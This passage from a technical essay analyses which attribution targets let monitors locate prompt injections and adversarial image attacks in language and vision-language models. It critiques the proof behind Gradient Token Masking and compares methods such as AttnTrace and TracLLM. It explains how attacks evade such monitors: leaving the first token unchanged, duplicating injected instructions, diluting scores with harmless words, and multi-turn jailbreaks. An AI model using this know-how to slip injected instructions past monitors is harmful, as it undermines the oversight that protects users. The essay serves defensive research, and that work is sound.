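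The small-perturbation assumption is harder to accept. It concerns the vectors that the image encoder produces. Attackers usually limit how far they change the pixels, but an encoder can turn a small change in pixels into a large change in vectors. Zhang and colleagues also test attacks with no limit on the pixels. The attack also has to change the later words drastically, so the perturbation can't be small in every way that matters. Smoothness is the least troubling of the four assumptions, although a bounded second derivative can still be large.

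The proof starts from the derivative of the log-probability. Because the probabilities sum to one, the derivative given earlier can be rewritten as a sum over the chosen token's rivals. For a chosen token $c$ with logit $z_c$ and probability $p_c$,

$$\nabla\log p_c=\sum_{k\neq c}p_k\,(\nabla z_c-\nabla z_k)$$

Each difference in the sum is weighted by a rival's probability, and those weights total $1-p_c$. Suppose there is only one rival, and some part of the input raises the chosen logit 2 units faster than the rival's. If the chosen token has a probability of 0.5, the gradient is 0.5 × 2 = 1. If its probability is 0.99, the gradient is 0.01 × 2 = 0.02, fifty times smaller. This effect is called softmax saturation, and it also makes later tokens contribute little to safety training.

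The second step is a Taylor expansion. The gradient at the doctored image equals the gradient at the clean image, plus the second derivatives multiplied by the distance between the two images' vectors, plus smaller terms. Since the distance is at most ε and the second derivatives are bounded, the two gradients differ by an amount of order ε.

### Does the theorem explain the failure?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the clean image's gradient dominates and hides the attack. The proof as written doesn't quite establish this, because its first step makes the clean gradient almost zero, and an error of order ε could easily be larger than that. The gap looks repairable, because the second derivatives of the log-probability also shrink in proportion to $1-p_c$, so near certainty the error term shrinks along with the main one.

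A more serious difficulty is that shrinking every score by the same factor doesn't change the ranking. Suppose one image region raises the chosen logit 2 units faster than its only rival, and another raises it 1 unit faster. At a probability of 0.5 their gradients are 1 and 0.5, and at 0.99 they are 0.02 and 0.01. A monitor that masks the highest-scoring regions would choose the same ones in both cases. With several rivals, the ranking can change if their relative probabilities change, but the overall shrinkage still doesn't affect it. Saturation does cause problems for a monitor with a fixed cut-off, and numerical errors matter more when the true scores are tiny, but rescaling or more precise arithmetic would do much to solve these practical problems.

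The raw logit doesn't saturate in this way, so explaining it would fix the problem if saturation were the only cause. But when Zhang and colleagues masked the regions picked out by a target they label "logit", 30.91% of attacks still succeeded with token alignment, compared with 0.91% without token alignment. If that label is literal, something other than saturation must be responsible.

The Taylor step can't be the explanation either, because it would apply to any smooth target. The log-probability of the attacker's whole text is also smooth, and if its second derivatives are bounded, its gradient at the doctored image is within order ε of its gradient at the clean one. By the same reasoning, that target would be useless, but Zhang and colleagues treat it as the standard that a score that takes less compute should match.

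What remains is a simpler objection, which I think is decisive.

 The gradient for the whole text is a sum with one term per token:

$$\nabla\log p(t_{1:l}\mid x)=\nabla\log p(t_1\mid x)+\sum_{i=2}^{l}\nabla\log p(t_i\mid x,t_{<i})$$

The first-token target includes only the first term. Under token alignment, the attacker doesn't need to change the first token, so the attack affects the later terms, which the target omits. This argument doesn't depend on the model's confidence or the size of the perturbation, and it applies to both text and images.

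### The injected text scores zero

The three-part model from earlier shows the omission in its purest form. Its injected text affects only the second word. With everything present, the log-probability of the first word, "The", is −0.011. Leave-one-out gives these scores:

| Part removed | Log-odds of "The" | Log-probability of "The" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's request, *u* | 0.5 | −0.474 | 0.463 |
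| Harmless document, *d* | 4.0 | −0.018 | 0.007 |
| Injected text, *s* | 4.5 | −0.011 | 0 |

A monitor that relied on these scores would clear the injected text and attribute the reply to the user. It would even find the harmless document more suspicious than the attack. The scores are faithful to their target, since the injected text did nothing to make the model write "The", but they don't explain the part of the reply that the attacker changed.

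Removing saturation still leaves the injected text with zero attribution. Suppose the request contributes 0.4 to the log-odds instead of 4, so the probability of "The" is only 0.71. Leave-one-out then gives the document 0.172, the request 0.133 and the injected text 0. Explaining the logit or the probability would also give the injected text zero, because no function of the first step's logits depends on it.

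A score of exactly zero is unlikely in a real model, because an injection will usually change the first token's probability at least slightly. That change may sometimes be enough to locate the attack. But its size needn't be related to what the injection does later, so a low score is poor evidence that a passage is safe.

### Looking past the first token

Some of the missing information may already exist inside the network when the model starts to reply. *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a pattern of internal activity linked to refusal that often persists even when a jailbreak suppresses the final refusal signal. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that if the software reinserts, partway through a response, the marker that opens the model's turn, the internal state at that marker reveals harmful content much more clearly than the state at the generated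 words. Both findings support detectors that read internal states, but they don't by themselves show which part of the input is responsible.

A monitor could also target a single later token. *The First Token Knows* (2026), which is about detecting factual errors, skips whitespace, punctuation and stock prefixes such as "Answer:" to reach the first token with some content. This sensibly avoids explaining formatting, but in the three-part model the method would stop at "The", because it doesn't skip ordinary words.

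The useful position to explain is the first one where the attack changed the reply. In the three-part model, that is the second word. To find it in general, a monitor would need to compare the reply with what the model would have written without the attack, for instance by contrasting a refusal with an answer. Otherwise, it has to explain enough of the reply to be sure of including that position.

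## The case for the whole response

When it is unclear where an attack changed a response, an attribution can explain the whole response. The sequence target is the sum of the log-probabilities of all the tokens in the finished response. Some methods divide this sum by the number of tokens, *T*, to get an average.

Dividing by *T* doesn't change the ranking of the input parts, because the response is fixed and *T* stays the same whichever part the monitor removes. The division does matter when a monitor compares scores across responses or applies a fixed cut-off.

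The main argument for explaining the whole response is that it includes the tokens the attacker wanted. An injection may have no effect on the first fifty words and change only the next ten, but removing it will still make those ten less probable. The monitor also doesn't have to guess the attacker's aim, because the response already contains whatever the attacker achieved.

Under teacher forcing, a leave-one-out score for the whole response is the sum of the drops at each token. For the three-part model, the drops are:

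| Part removed | Drop at "The" | Drop at the attacker's word | Whole response |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's request, *u* | 0.463 | −0.016 | 0.447 |
| Harmless document, *d* | 0.007 | 0 | 0.007 |
| Injected text, *s* | 0 | 2.109 | 2.109 |

The injected text scored zero when the monitor explained only the first word, but it scores nearly five times as high as the user's request when the monitor explains the whole response. This is the result an investigator would want. The request's small negative score at the second word is also right, since the request made the attacker's choice less likely.

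### When several passages have the same effect

Leave-one-out can still fail badly if the attacker plants the same instruction twice. Suppose the three-part model gets a second copy of the injected text, which also adds 6 to the log-odds of the attacker's word. The log-odds are then 10 with both copies and 4 with only one. At 4, the word still has a probability of 0.982, so each copy scores only 0.018. The user's request scores 0.463 and looks far more responsible, even though removing both copies together would lower the log-probability by 2.127.

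A genuine passage can hide an injected one in the same way. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes a question about the release date of the second season of the television series *Andor*. An injected instruction tells the model to output a date, and a genuine passage in the context gives the same date. Removing either one alone may barely lower the probability of the answer.

The Shapley value handles this better because it averages a passage's effect over every order of adding the passages. In the two-copy example, with the request and the document always present, the first copy added raises the log-probability by 2.109 and the second by 0.018. Each copy comes first in half of the orders, so each scores 1.063. But the number of orders grows so fast with the number of passages that, for a long context, methods can only sample a few orders.

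ContextCite, an earlier method that Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe, repeatedly removes a random set of passages and records the probability of the original response. It then fits a linear formula that predicts this probability from which passages were present, and uses each passage's weight as its score. Some of the removed sets include every copy of an injected instruction, so the formula can capture an effect that leave-one-out misses. But such sets can be rare. With five copies and an even chance of removing each passage, only one set in 32 includes all five.

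ContextCite has to repeat this work for every response. Cohen-Wang and colleagues designed AT2 to do most of it once, in advance. AT2 uses attention weights, the numbers that set how much each token draws on each earlier one. A model has many attention heads, each with its own weights, and some heads' weights predict influence much better than others. AT2 learns one coefficient per head by predicting the results of removal experiments on a set of training examples. To score a passage for a new response, it multiplies each head's attention from the response's tokens to the passage by that head's coefficient and adds up the results.

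TracLLM keeps the removal experiments but narrows the search. It divides the context into groups of passages, scores each group, keeps the best few and splits those in half, repeating until each remaining group is a single passage. It also changes the Shapley value to average only a passage's largest effects, for example the top fifth, because a plain average would understate the importance of passages that matter mainly in combination. For instance, "Alice is taller than Bob" does little to support the answer "Alice is taller than Charlie" until "Bob is taller than Charlie" is also present. Finally, TracLLM scores each passage with several methods and keeps the highest score. Wang and colleagues report that it found 89% of the texts planted by PoisonedRAG, an attack that adds false passages to a database the model searches.

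*AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025), a later method from the same group, returns to attention. Attention has its own problem with copies, because each token's attention weights sum to one. If a head weights *m* planted tokens equally, each can get at most 1/*m* of its attention. AttnTrace therefore draws 30 random subsets, each containing 40% of the passages, so that a copy often appears with fewer other copies. Within each passage, it averages only the five tokens that receive the most attention, since the weights on the others are mostly noise.

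Wang and colleagues compared these methods on questions from the MuSiQue dataset, with contexts averaging about 11,000 words. In five places in each context, they inserted an instruction to output a wrong answer. They then split the context into 100-word passages and had each method pick five. Precision is the share of those five that contained injected text.

| Method | Precision | Seconds per response |
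|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.06 | 8.8 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 | 192.1 |
| Shapley value (sampled) | 0.68 | 455.9 |
| ContextCite | 0.72 | 410.7 |
| AT2 | 0.87 | 2.6 |
| Each passage on its own | 0.94 | 4.2 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 403.7 |
| AttnTrace | 0.99 | 21.7 |

Leave-one-out's 0.17 is about what we would expect from the two-copy example. The good result for scoring each passage on its own is more surprising. This method gives the model one passage at a time and records how probable the response is, so it suits an attack in which each copy is enough on its own. It would do much worse if the model had to combine two planted passages.

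Deleting the passages that AttnTrace picked also stopped most attacks. In a version with three copies of the instruction, the attack success rate fell from 77% to 1%. When GPT-5 wrote the answers and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B did the tracing, the rate fell from 60% to zero. A company without access to its main model's internals could therefore still use the method, at least against attacks like these.

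However, the experiment suits the sequence target unusually well. The injected instruction told the model what answer to output, so a successful attack would typically have left little else in the response. Wang and colleagues give one example with a longer reply, in which GPT-4o-mini reviewed an 18,350-word paper containing a hidden request for a positive review. AttnTrace ranked the passage with the request first. But that request affected the tone of the whole review, so the example provides little evidence about attacks that change one sentence of a long reply.

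Removal also leaves a gap in the text, and a method has to decide what goes there. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, average over every token *v* that could have stood at position *μ* of the prompt, weighting each by how probable it is given the rest of the prompt:

$$A_\mu=\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{\sum_{v}p(v\mid x_{-\mu})\;p(y\mid x_{\mu\to v})}$$

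Here $x_{-\mu}$ is the prompt with that position left open, and $x_{\mu\to v}$ is the prompt with *v* placed there. Summing over replacements avoids broken sentences, but it would probably make the problem with copies worse. If the same instruction appears elsewhere in the prompt, the model can work out the missing token from the copy, so nearly all the weight falls on the original token and the score is close to zero. The sum also becomes impractical for a whole planted sentence, which has far too many possible replacements.

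### Waiting for the response

All these methods need a finished response. Wang and colleagues present AttnTrace as a forensic tool for cases where a user, a developer or another detector has already noticed a bad output. A monitor could instead hold back every reply until it has scored the context. Waiting for the whole reply and the attribution may be acceptable in a chat, but holding back the reply is less useful when an agent sends an email halfway through its work, unless the monitor scores each proposed action before it runs.

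Attribution can still help when nobody has raised an alarm. DataSentinel, a detector of injected instructions, flagged all the clean long contexts that Wang and colleagues gave it. When they gave it only the three passages that AttnTrace ranked highest, it flagged 6% of the clean cases and missed between 0% and 21% of attacks, depending on the type. It seems sensible to use attribution to select passages and a detector to judge them, because some passage always ranks highest, even in a harmless conversation, so a ranking alone can't show that an attack took place.

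### How harmless words dilute the score

The sequence target includes all the other words in the reply as well as the attacker's. In the three-part model, suppose the reply has five harmless words before the attacker's word instead of one, and each depends on the input just as "The" does. Removing the injected text still lowers the log-probability by 2.109, but removing the request now lowers it by 5 × 0.463 − 0.016, or about 2.30. Four extra harmless words are enough to make the request rank above the injection, although the attack is exactly as strong as before.

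Averaging doesn't help, because it divides both scores by six. It also creates a problem for a monitor with a fixed cut-off. Suppose an injection raises the log-probability of each of ten harmful tokens by 3. If those ten tokens are the whole response, the injection's average score is 3. If they are part of a 500-token response and the injection affects no other tokens, its average score is 30/500, or 0.06. A monitor that flags anything above 0.5 would flag only the short response, although both contain the same harmful text.

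Effects can also cancel. An injected instruction may compete with the user's task and make the ordinary part of the reply slightly less probable. If it lowers the log-probability of each of 200 harmless tokens by 0.15 and raises that of each of ten harmful tokens by 3, the changes sum to zero.

A monitor can avoid much of this by explaining only the suspicious part of the reply. This takes little extra work with leave-one-out, because teacher forcing gives the drop at every token and the monitor can sum the drops over any stretch. In the six-word example, explaining only the attacker's word gives the injection a score of 2.109 and the request a score of −0.016. But something has to pick out the suspicious part first, and a monitor that tries every stretch and keeps the most alarming one will also raise more false alarms on long, harmless replies.

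### Credit that stops at the model's own words

Dilution is worse when a short opening leads to a long harmful passage. In the earlier example, where an injection raises the probability of an opening word from 1% to 90%, the injection scores about 4.5 whether the rest of the reply is one harmful sentence or ten pages.

*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* introduces a fix called CAGE, which passes credit back through the generated words. Suppose an attribution gives 0.9 of the credit for the first generated word to an injected sentence and 0.1 to the user's request. For the second word, it gives 0.8 to the first word and 0.2 to the request. If we count only the credit that goes directly to the prompt, the injection gets none for the second word. CAGE divides the first word's 0.8 between the injection and the request in the same 0.9 to 0.1 split, so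 the injection gets 0.72 and the request gets 0.08 plus its direct 0.2, for a total of 0.28.

For longer responses, CAGE puts these shares in a matrix *A*, where the entry in row *i* and column *j* is the share of token *i*'s credit that goes directly to token *j*. Multiplying *A* by itself gives the credit that passes through one intermediate token, and higher powers cover longer chains. The total is

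$$Y=A+A^2+A^3+\cdots=A(I-A)^{-1}$$

where *I* is the identity matrix. The series ends after finitely many terms because each token depends only on earlier ones. On maths problems with irrelevant sentences mixed in, CAGE improved a measure of how evenly the scores covered the necessary sentences by 40% on average. It also won all 80 of the paper's main deletion comparisons, which measure how quickly the response becomes improbable as the top-ranked sentences disappear.

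CAGE makes dilution worse if the monitor explains the whole reply, because it sets negative scores to zero and rescales each token's credit to sum to one, which discards the size of each effect. In the original three-part model, the injected text gets all the credit for the attacker's word, for a score of 1. The request gets 0.985 for "The", although its effect there was less than a quarter as large. One more harmless word of the same kind would raise the request's score to 1.97, above that of the injected text. The monitor can avoid this problem by starting from the harmful part of the reply, since CAGE can start from any chosen part.

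*Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (Pan et al., 2026) handles long reasoning in a similar way. Its method, FlashTrace, scores a whole span of output at once, then traces the credit assigned to intermediate reasoning further back. Even one tracing step made the scores more faithful, and the method ran more than 130 times as fast as existing ones. Speed matters because reasoning can run to thousands of tokens.

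Attribution can also stop too early in a conversation with many turns. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) gives the example of an airline assistant that tells a customer their travel insurance will provide a full refund. A single attribution points to the message confirming the cancellation, which doesn't mention insurance. The claim came from the customer's health problem and an insurance record that the assistant had looked up much earlier. Tokengeist attributes the claim to earlier turns, then attributes those turns, and repeats this until it reaches a message from the user or the system prompt. Across four models, this raised the share of true sources found from 11–38% to 82–94%. Language models produced the reference answers, with human checks on a sample, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

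A monitor for prompt injection would have to change one of Tokengeist's rules. When the trace reaches a tool result, such as the output of a web search, it continues to the assistant's request for that tool and looks for what prompted the request. This is reasonable when tools return trustworthy data. But in an indirect injection, the attacker's text often enters through the tool result, so the trace should be able to stop there and mark it as a source.

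### Blaming the target or the gradient

Subramanian, Islam and Khan (2026) report the most discouraging result for the sequence target in *Beyond Unsafe Detection*. They studied multi-turn jailbreaks, in which a user leads a model step by step to an unsafe answer. To find the responsible text, they replaced spans of the user's words with neutral phrases, replayed the conversation and measured how much safer the model's behaviour became. They then tested whether gradients could find the same spans, using the average log-probability of the first unsafe response as the target.

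The gradient methods did barely better than chance. On AUROC (the AUC described earlier), where guessing scores 50, Integrated Gradients scored 53.3 and multiplying the gradient by the input scored 51.7. A probe, a separate model that Subramanian and colleagues trained to find such evidence, scored 94.4. Its training labels were made in the same way as the test labels, which gave it an advantage, but this doesn't explain why the gradient methods did so poorly.

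The target probably causes part of this failure. The labels record whether a span made the model behave unsafely, while the target measures how probable one exact wording was. A phrase that sets the topic can make that wording much more probable without affecting whether the model refuses. Averaging over a long answer gives further weight to ordinary words about the topic.

There is also evidence against the gradients. Subramanian and colleagues point out that a gradient measures the effect of a tiny change, while their labels came from replacing whole spans. The two can disagree when an effect is spread over many words or when the model is already nearly certain. The gradients did better at finding whole turns with the same target. Gradient times input ranked a responsible turn first in 71.6% of conversations, compared with 83.5% for the probe. This suggests that the target carries some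 information about the attack, although guessing might also do fairly well because the researchers tested only a few turns in many conversations.

The MuSiQue comparison separates the effect of the target from that of the method more clearly. The gradient method, leave-one-out and TracLLM all explained the probability of the same response, so the target can't account for the range in their precision, from 0.06 to 0.94. However, the gradient method in this test ignored whether a word raised or lowered the probability, so a better version might have scored higher.

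In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025) also kept the sequence target fixed while changing the method. They trained models to rely on the same input words when explaining an answer as when giving it. The improvement carried over to new subjects, but not from Integrated Gradients to LIME, which removes random sets of words much as ContextCite removes passages. The two methods apparently measure different kinds of influence even when they explain the same number.

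Newer methods try to keep the sequence target and fix the gradient. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Maliha and colleagues, 2026) adds second derivatives, which describe how the gradient changes. *DeltaTrace* runs the model on the original prompt and on a masked one, then replaces each local slope inside the network with the slope of the straight line between the two runs. In the earlier example of an output that levels off, this slope is one half instead of zero, which gives *x* its proper credit.

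In deletion tests on maths problems, where lower scores are better, DeltaTrace scored 0.232, compared with 0.349 for FlashTrace and 0.380 for a method that removes parts of the prompt. FlashTrace did better when the model had to retrieve eight separate facts, scoring 0.352 to DeltaTrace's 0.429. These tests contained no attacks, so they show only that better methods exist for explaining the same target.

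Removing each labelled span from the multi-turn jailbreaks that Subramanian and colleagues collected, and recording how far the log-probability of the unsafe response falls, would help show whether the problem is the gradients or the target. If those drops identified the responsible spans, the problem would be the gradients; otherwise, it would be the target. The study's own removal test doesn't answer this because it measures the probe's estimate of danger instead of the response's probability. For injections that dictate a short answer, existing evidence already points mainly to the gradients. For gradual jailbreaks, the target is probably a large part of the problem, since the exact wording of an unsafe answer depends on much more than the model's decision to give one.

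## The case for the hidden-state norm

A monitor that explains the whole response has to wait for the model to write it, and one that explains only the first token misses attacks that leave that token unchanged. The hidden-state norm is meant to avoid both problems. It is the length of the internal vector from which the model predicts its first token, so a monitor can compute it before the model writes anything. *Localization then Neutralization* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a second version of the paper that described token alignment, uses the norm in Gradient Token Masking (GTM), a defence for models that read both images and text.

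### How Gradient Token Masking works

Once the image encoder has turned the picture into vectors $e_1,\dots,e_n$, one for each region, the model runs forward until it has $h_1$, its last hidden vector at the position where the reply will start. A single backward pass gives every region a score:

$$s_j=\big\lVert\nabla_{e_j}\lVert h_1\rVert_2\big\rVert_2$$

The inner length is the target, and the outer length reduces each region's gradient to one number. GTM replaces the highest-scoring 5% of the image vectors with zeros before the model generates its reply. When Zhang and colleagues masked more than 5%, attack success fell only a little further and performance on ordinary tasks got worse.

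The score is a length, so it has no sign, and a region that would shorten $h_1$ ranks as high as one that would lengthen it by the same amount. GTM also does not check whether an attack is present, so it masks 5% of every image, including harmless ones.

GTM has two practical advantages. First, it adds only about a fifth of a second to each query and raises memory use from 15.66 to 16.96 GiB. DiffPure, which cleans the image with a separate image-generating model, adds about four seconds, and the slowest rival defence adds about 22. Second, GTM doesn't require knowing what the attacker wants the model to write. However, explaining the first token has both advantages too.

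According to Theorem 3.4, the hidden-state norm ranks the image regions almost exactly as the gradient of the attacker's whole text would. Zhang and colleagues call this a "theoretical guarantee for accurate localization". If the theorem held, a defender could get the sequence target's ranking before the model generated any text, and without knowing the attacker's text. That would remove most of the reasons for using any other target on images.

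### The proof of Theorem 3.4

The proof starts from the attacker's loss, $\mathcal{L}=-\log p(t_{1:l}\mid x)$, where $t_{1:l}$ is the attacker's text and $x$ is the user's prompt, with the doctored image in place. The gradient of this loss is a sum with one term per token. The paper's theorem on token alignment implies that the first token's term is nearly the same as it would be for the clean image, so the proof treats it as a background term $b_j$ unrelated to the attack.

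For the later tokens, the proof supposes that the image affects their probabilities mainly through $h_1$. Each later log-probability is then approximately some function $\Psi_i(h_1)$. Write $J_j$ for the matrix of derivatives of $h_1$ with respect to region $j$, and $g=-\sum_{i\ge2}\partial\Psi_i/\partial h_1$ for the gradient of the later tokens' loss with respect to $h_1$. The chain rule gives the first formula below, and differentiating the norm gives the second:

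$$\nabla_{e_j}\mathcal{L}\approx J_j^{\top}g+b_j,\qquad \nabla_{e_j}\lVert h_1\rVert_2=\frac{J_j^{\top}h_1}{\lVert h_1\rVert_2}$$

Both apply the same matrix, but to different vectors, $g$ and $h_1$. Assumption B7 closes the gap by supposing that $g\approx\lambda h_1$ for some positive number λ. Substituting this gives

$$\nabla_{e_j}\mathcal{L}\approx\lambda\lVert h_1\rVert_2\,\nabla_{e_j}\lVert h_1\rVert_2+b_j$$

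The factor $\lambda\lVert h_1\rVert_2$ is the same for every region, so, apart from the background term, the two gradients rank the regions identically.

The background term causes a small problem because it can change how regions rank. According to the proof, it varies slowly from region to region and so acts like a constant, but adding even a constant vector to two others can change which is longer. Suppose two regions contribute −3 and +2 along some direction, so the first ranks higher. Adding a background of +2 to both gives −1 and +4, so the second ranks higher. This matters little when the model is nearly certain of its first token, because the background term is then close to zero.

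Assumption B7 is a much bigger problem, because it contains most of the conclusion. The main text states the theorem for a successful attack under token alignment and local linearity, and B7 appears only in the appendix, without an argument for it. B7 requires the cosine of the angle between $g$ and $h_1$ to be close to 1, but there is no obvious reason for them to be parallel. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, typical of a model with seven billion parameters, the cosine between two unrelated directions usually has a magnitude of only about 0.016.

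The same proof would work for almost any number the model computes at the first step. For example, the logit of "banana" is $w^{\top}h_1$ for a fixed vector $w$, so its gradient for region $j$ is $J_j^{\top}w$. If we assume that $g$ is parallel to $w$, then the logit of "banana" ranks image regions just as the attacker's full text does. Hardly anyone would accept that result, because the assumption has no support. The assumption about $h_1$ sounds more natural, but the proof doesn't support it either.

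The sign of λ is also odd. Since $g$ is the gradient of a loss, a positive λ means that lengthening $h_1$ would make the attacker's text *less* probable. This doesn't affect the proof, because the score ignores signs, but it suggests that B7 doesn't describe a known attack mechanism.

### Later words don't read the final vector

The step before B7, in which the image affects later words through $h_1$, conflicts with how a standard transformer works. A transformer keeps one vector for each position in the text and updates it layer by layer. Through attention, each layer can use the vectors that the layer below produced at the same position and at earlier ones. Fan, Lavril and colleagues (2020), in *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory*, pointed out that the model therefore can't use its highest-level results from earlier positions when it processes later ones. The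 vector $h_1$ is one of those results. It comes out of the last layer, so no layer above can use it.

*Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (Tirosh, Amos and Geva, 2026) describes the two routes by which information can move from one position to the next. Attention carries information only upwards through the layers. The written token, which the last vector helps to choose, re-enters the model at the bottom. This second route is very narrow, because one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits.

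Neither route helps the proof. Attention never takes $h_1$ as input, and the loss $\mathcal{L}$ holds the attacker's text fixed, so a small change to the image can't change the token that re-enters. The later log-probabilities therefore don't depend on $h_1$, and their derivatives with respect to it are zero. This makes $g$ zero, so it can't equal a positive multiple of $h_1$. Letting the model generate freely wouldn't help either. Under token alignment, it generates the same first token with or without the attack, so that token carries no information about the attack to the later steps.

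This limit affects how well transformers perform. Fan and colleagues trained a standard transformer to work out where someone ends up in a small grid after 100 random moves. It was right 68% of the time, while a version that could read its own earlier high-level results was right every time. Tirosh and colleagues built a language model that passes both the chosen token and its probabilities for the likeliest next tokens on to the next step. In models like these, $h_1$ would influence later words directly and the first half of the proof would be more plausible, although B7 would still need an argument. The models that Zhang and colleagues tested (Qwen2-VL, Phi-3-Vision and LLaVA-v1.5) lack this kind of feedback.

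The norm could still be useful if $h_1$ reflected the causes of the later words without being one itself. Later positions read the image vectors directly, and they also read what the middle layers computed at the first position. Each layer adds its result to the vector it receives, so the information that later positions read from a middle layer may still be present in $h_1$ after the last layer. This seems to be the best argument for the hidden-state norm, and it doesn't depend on Theorem 3.4.

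But $h_1$ is not guaranteed to contain a clear trace of the attack. An image with 500 regions has 500 times as many numbers as $h_1$, so many small changes to the image leave $h_1$ the same, and some of these may still change the later words. Even if $h_1$ contained a clear trace, the norm would reduce thousands of numbers to one. A monitor could instead explain a middle-layer vector, which later positions can at least read, but its designers would still have to choose a direction in that vector that reflects the attack.

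### What the length measures

GTM's score is the same quantity as Temperature Scope, which Liu and colleagues offer as an explanation of the model's confidence. Both take the gradient of a hidden vector's length and then the length of that gradient. Liu and colleagues recommend it mainly for numerical forecasting, where the model spreads its probability over neighbouring numbers, to find which past values made that spread wide or narrow. On their interpretation, GTM masks the image regions that most affect how sure the model is of its first token. It isn't obvious why those regions would be responsible for an attack that changes the tenth token.

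The confidence interpretation also depends on where in the network the vector comes from. Most current language models end with a normalisation layer, which rescales the last vector before the model turns it into logits. Liu and colleagues take the vector after this layer, where doubling its length would double every gap between logits. Zhang and colleagues define $h_1$ only as the vector at the last hidden layer, which could mean before or after normalisation.

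The vector's length before the normalisation layer has almost no effect on the prediction. This layer usually divides the vector by the root mean square of its coordinates, so a vector twice as long gives the same output. A region could therefore score highly by greatly lengthening $h_1$ without changing the probability of any word.

After the layer, the length does affect the logits, but it can't vary freely. The layer multiplies each coordinate $h_k$ by a learned constant $\gamma_k$, called a gain, as well as dividing by the root mean square. For a vector with $m$ coordinates, the squared length of the output $y$ is

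$$\lVert y\rVert_2^2=m\,\frac{\sum_k\gamma_k^2h_k^2}{\sum_k h_k^2}$$

This is *m* times a weighted average of the squared gains. If the gains were all equal, the length would be the same for every input and every region would score zero. In a trained model the gains differ, so the length grows when the vector shifts towards coordinates with large gains. But the length changes only when the direction does, and a change of direction can itself raise or lower the model's confidence, so calling the length "confidence" is a simplification even here.

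Despite this, the length did well in the removal tests that Liu and colleagues ran on ordinary text. Across six models and two tasks, it beat the raw logit in eight of twelve comparisons, tied in one and lost in three. The gaps were 0.14 to 0.21 in the four comparisons on Qwen models and at most 0.07 in the other eight. These tests support the length as a guide to what influences the next token, but they don't measure influence on later tokens.

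### A trace of the injection

The three-part model shows how the norm can find an injection that the first-token target misses, and also how it can fail. Suppose that the model's hidden state at the first step has two coordinates:

$$h=(4u+0.5d,\;\;cs)$$

The first coordinate is the log-odds of "The" over "I", as before. The second holds a trace of the injected text, and the first word doesn't depend on it. The number *c* sets how strong the trace is. Removing each part lowers the norm by these amounts:

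| Part removed | Strong trace (*c* = 3) | No trace (*c* = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| User's request, *u* | 2.37 | 4.00 |
| Harmless document, *d* | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| Injected text, *s* | 0.91 | 0 |

With a strong trace, the injected text scores more than twice as high as the document, whereas it scored zero with the first-token target. The request still scores highest, but GTM scores only image regions. If the request were typed and the document and injected text were parts of an image, GTM would mask the injected text first.

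With no trace, the norm can't detect the injected text. The attack is equally strong in both cases because the log-odds at the second word, −2*u* + 6*s*, don't depend on *c*. The injected text outranks the document only when *c* is above about 2.06, but the attack works just as well when *c* is lower.

Harmless content can also change the hidden state. Suppose that *c* is 3 and the document adds 10 to a third coordinate that has no effect on either word. Removing the document then lowers the norm by 6.37, while removing the injected text lowers it by only 0.40. The model writes the same reply as before, but the document now gets the higher score. A high score shows that a region changed the hidden state, but the change may have nothing to do with the reply.

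### How well the defence works

GTM stopped nearly all image-only attacks when attackers didn't plan for it, but those who did succeeded more often. Zhang and colleagues first tested it on VMA, which alters an image to pursue one of five goals, such as replacing the answer or extracting private information, with a particular prompt. GTM reduced the average attack success rate from 90.5% to zero on Qwen2-VL, from 99.1% to 1.6% on Phi-3-Vision and from 99.6% to 1.3% on LLaVA-v1.5.

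They also tested ImgHijack, an attack that makes one image work across many prompts. When the attacker could change every pixel, within limits that ranged from tight to none, undefended models always produced the attacker's chosen string. Models with GTM produced it between 0 and 5.5% of the time. GTM's weakest result was against a 320-pixel patch that moved around the image, where the attack's success rate fell from 48.2% to 13.6%.

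GTM did less well against jailbreaks that change the text of the prompt as well as the image:

| Attack | No defence | GTM | CIDER |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAP | 30.91% | 20.91% | 30.91% |
| UMK | 98.18% | 24.55% | 0% |
| JPS | 99.09% | 10.00% | 4.55% |

This is expected, since masking the image leaves the attacker's words in place. CIDER, a rival defence that checks the image against the text, did better on two of the three but didn't help at all with BAP.

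These results are good evidence for masking a few image regions, but much weaker evidence for using the norm as the target, because most of them would probably look similar with a first-token target. In all six sample exchanges the paper prints, the attacked and defended replies begin with different words, such as "Sure" and "Sorry" in the jailbreak. When the first words differ, explaining the first token should work well, and a direct comparison found that it did.

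### The norm against the first token

Zhang and colleagues compared the two targets by using each to choose which regions to mask. They did this first on attacks sorted by whether the first token was aligned, then on two jailbreaks, UltraBreak and JPS, that steer how the reply begins. The table gives the attack success rates and the case counts they imply.

| Attacks | First-token masking | Norm masking | Implied cases |
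|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned | 0.91% | 0.91% | 110 |
| Aligned | 30.91% | 24.55% | 110 |
| UltraBreak | 13.08% | 7.88% | 520 |
| JPS | 31.54% | 20.19% | 520 |

The aligned test bears most directly on the theory, but its result is inconclusive. The percentages fit 34 successful attacks out of 110 with first-token masking and 27 out of 110 with the norm. If these were independent samples, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 29% of the time. If both methods faced the same 110 attacks, a case-by-case comparison could be more informative. For example, chance would be an unlikely explanation if the norm stopped every attack that the first-token score stopped plus seven more, but the totals don't show whether this happened.

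Token alignment also hurt the norm almost as much as it hurt the first-token score, with aligned attacks succeeding 26 more times than misaligned ones against the norm and 33 more times against the first-token score. If the norm ranked regions as attribution of the attacker's full text would, alignment should have made much less difference, unless the full-text ranking also fails in these cases. Either way, the defence let through about a quarter of the attacks that the norm was supposed to handle.

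The later comparisons are better evidence. Zhang and colleagues used the full AdvBench set of 520 harmful requests, and their percentages are consistent with 68 successes against 41 for UltraBreak and 164 against 105 for JPS. If the cases are independent, gaps this large would arise by chance about 6 times in 1,000 for UltraBreak and 3 times in 100,000 for JPS.

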